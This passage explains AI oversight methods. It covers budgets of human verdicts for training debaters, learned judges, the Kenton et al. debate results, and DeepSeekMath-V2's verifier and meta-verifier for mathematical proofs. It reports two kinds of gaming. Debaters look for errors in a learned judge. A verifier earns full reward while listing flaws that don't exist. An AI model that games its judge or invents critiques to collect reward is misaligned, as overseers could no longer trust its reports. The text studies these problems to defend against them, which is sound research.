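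The size of the tree doesn't appear directly in the formula, but a larger tree can still raise r if larger arguments are more fragile, or v if people have to check steps along the path. Longer arguments may also make each verdict slower.

If raters' errors are random, a budget of 30,000 verdicts may train a model better when it covers 30,000 different debates once each than when it covers 10,000 debates three times each, because the model can average out the errors across similar debates. Some debates still need repeated verdicts to measure how much raters disagree. Neither approach removes a bias that all the raters share, and the model will learn that bias.

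### Judges that learn from people

The other 99% of debates in this example go to a learned judge, a model trained to predict human verdicts. Debaters try to win over this model, so they look for errors in its predictions. A learned judge that agrees with people on 99% of ordinary debates could do much worse on debates late in training. People would therefore need to keep judging new debates as the debaters improve, instead of spending the whole budget at the start.

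Kenton and colleagues used no human verdicts and kept their judge unchanged throughout training. They mention updating the judge as an alternative, but think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because the debaters' abilities help the judge. Their result supports this for mathematics problems, where they could measure the judge's errors against known answers. For contracts, people would have to supply those answers.

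Under the plan in the 2023 debate paper, people give verdicts during training but not after deployment. If the 30,000 verdicts in the example produced a system that answered 100 million questions, people would have given three verdicts for every 10,000 answers.

Bob's reliability is therefore very important. If he wrongly objects to 1% of 100 million good answers, users lose a million of them. If he misses a flaw, no person sees it. The guarantee also assumes that both debaters behave on new questions as they did in training, including on questions that people would have had to learn something new to judge.

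### Models that check critiques

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical system that gradually replaced human verdicts with critiques of critiques. Mathematicians first scored a set of AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing problems that didn't exist.

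To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these scores to check whether the problems in a critique were real and justified the score the verifier gave the proof. Adding the meta-verifier's feedback to the verifier's training raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the proof scores less accurate.

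The researchers then used the two levels to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof. When a critique reported a problem, the system checked it several times and kept the critique if most of the checks agreed with it. A proof received a low score if enough critiques supported that score, and full marks if the checks confirmed no problems. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

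The second level is useful because repeated searches find more real flaws but also produce more false alarms. Suppose one critique has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the critiques are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 will find it. But if each critique also has a 1% chance of reporting a false problem in a sound proof, that proof has only a 53% chance of passing all 64. Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier can remove many false alarms with little extra work.

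For the hardest competition problems, the final system kept improving its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts gave the best proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. All 64 checks came from the same model, so a flaw the model could never recognise would have passed all of them.
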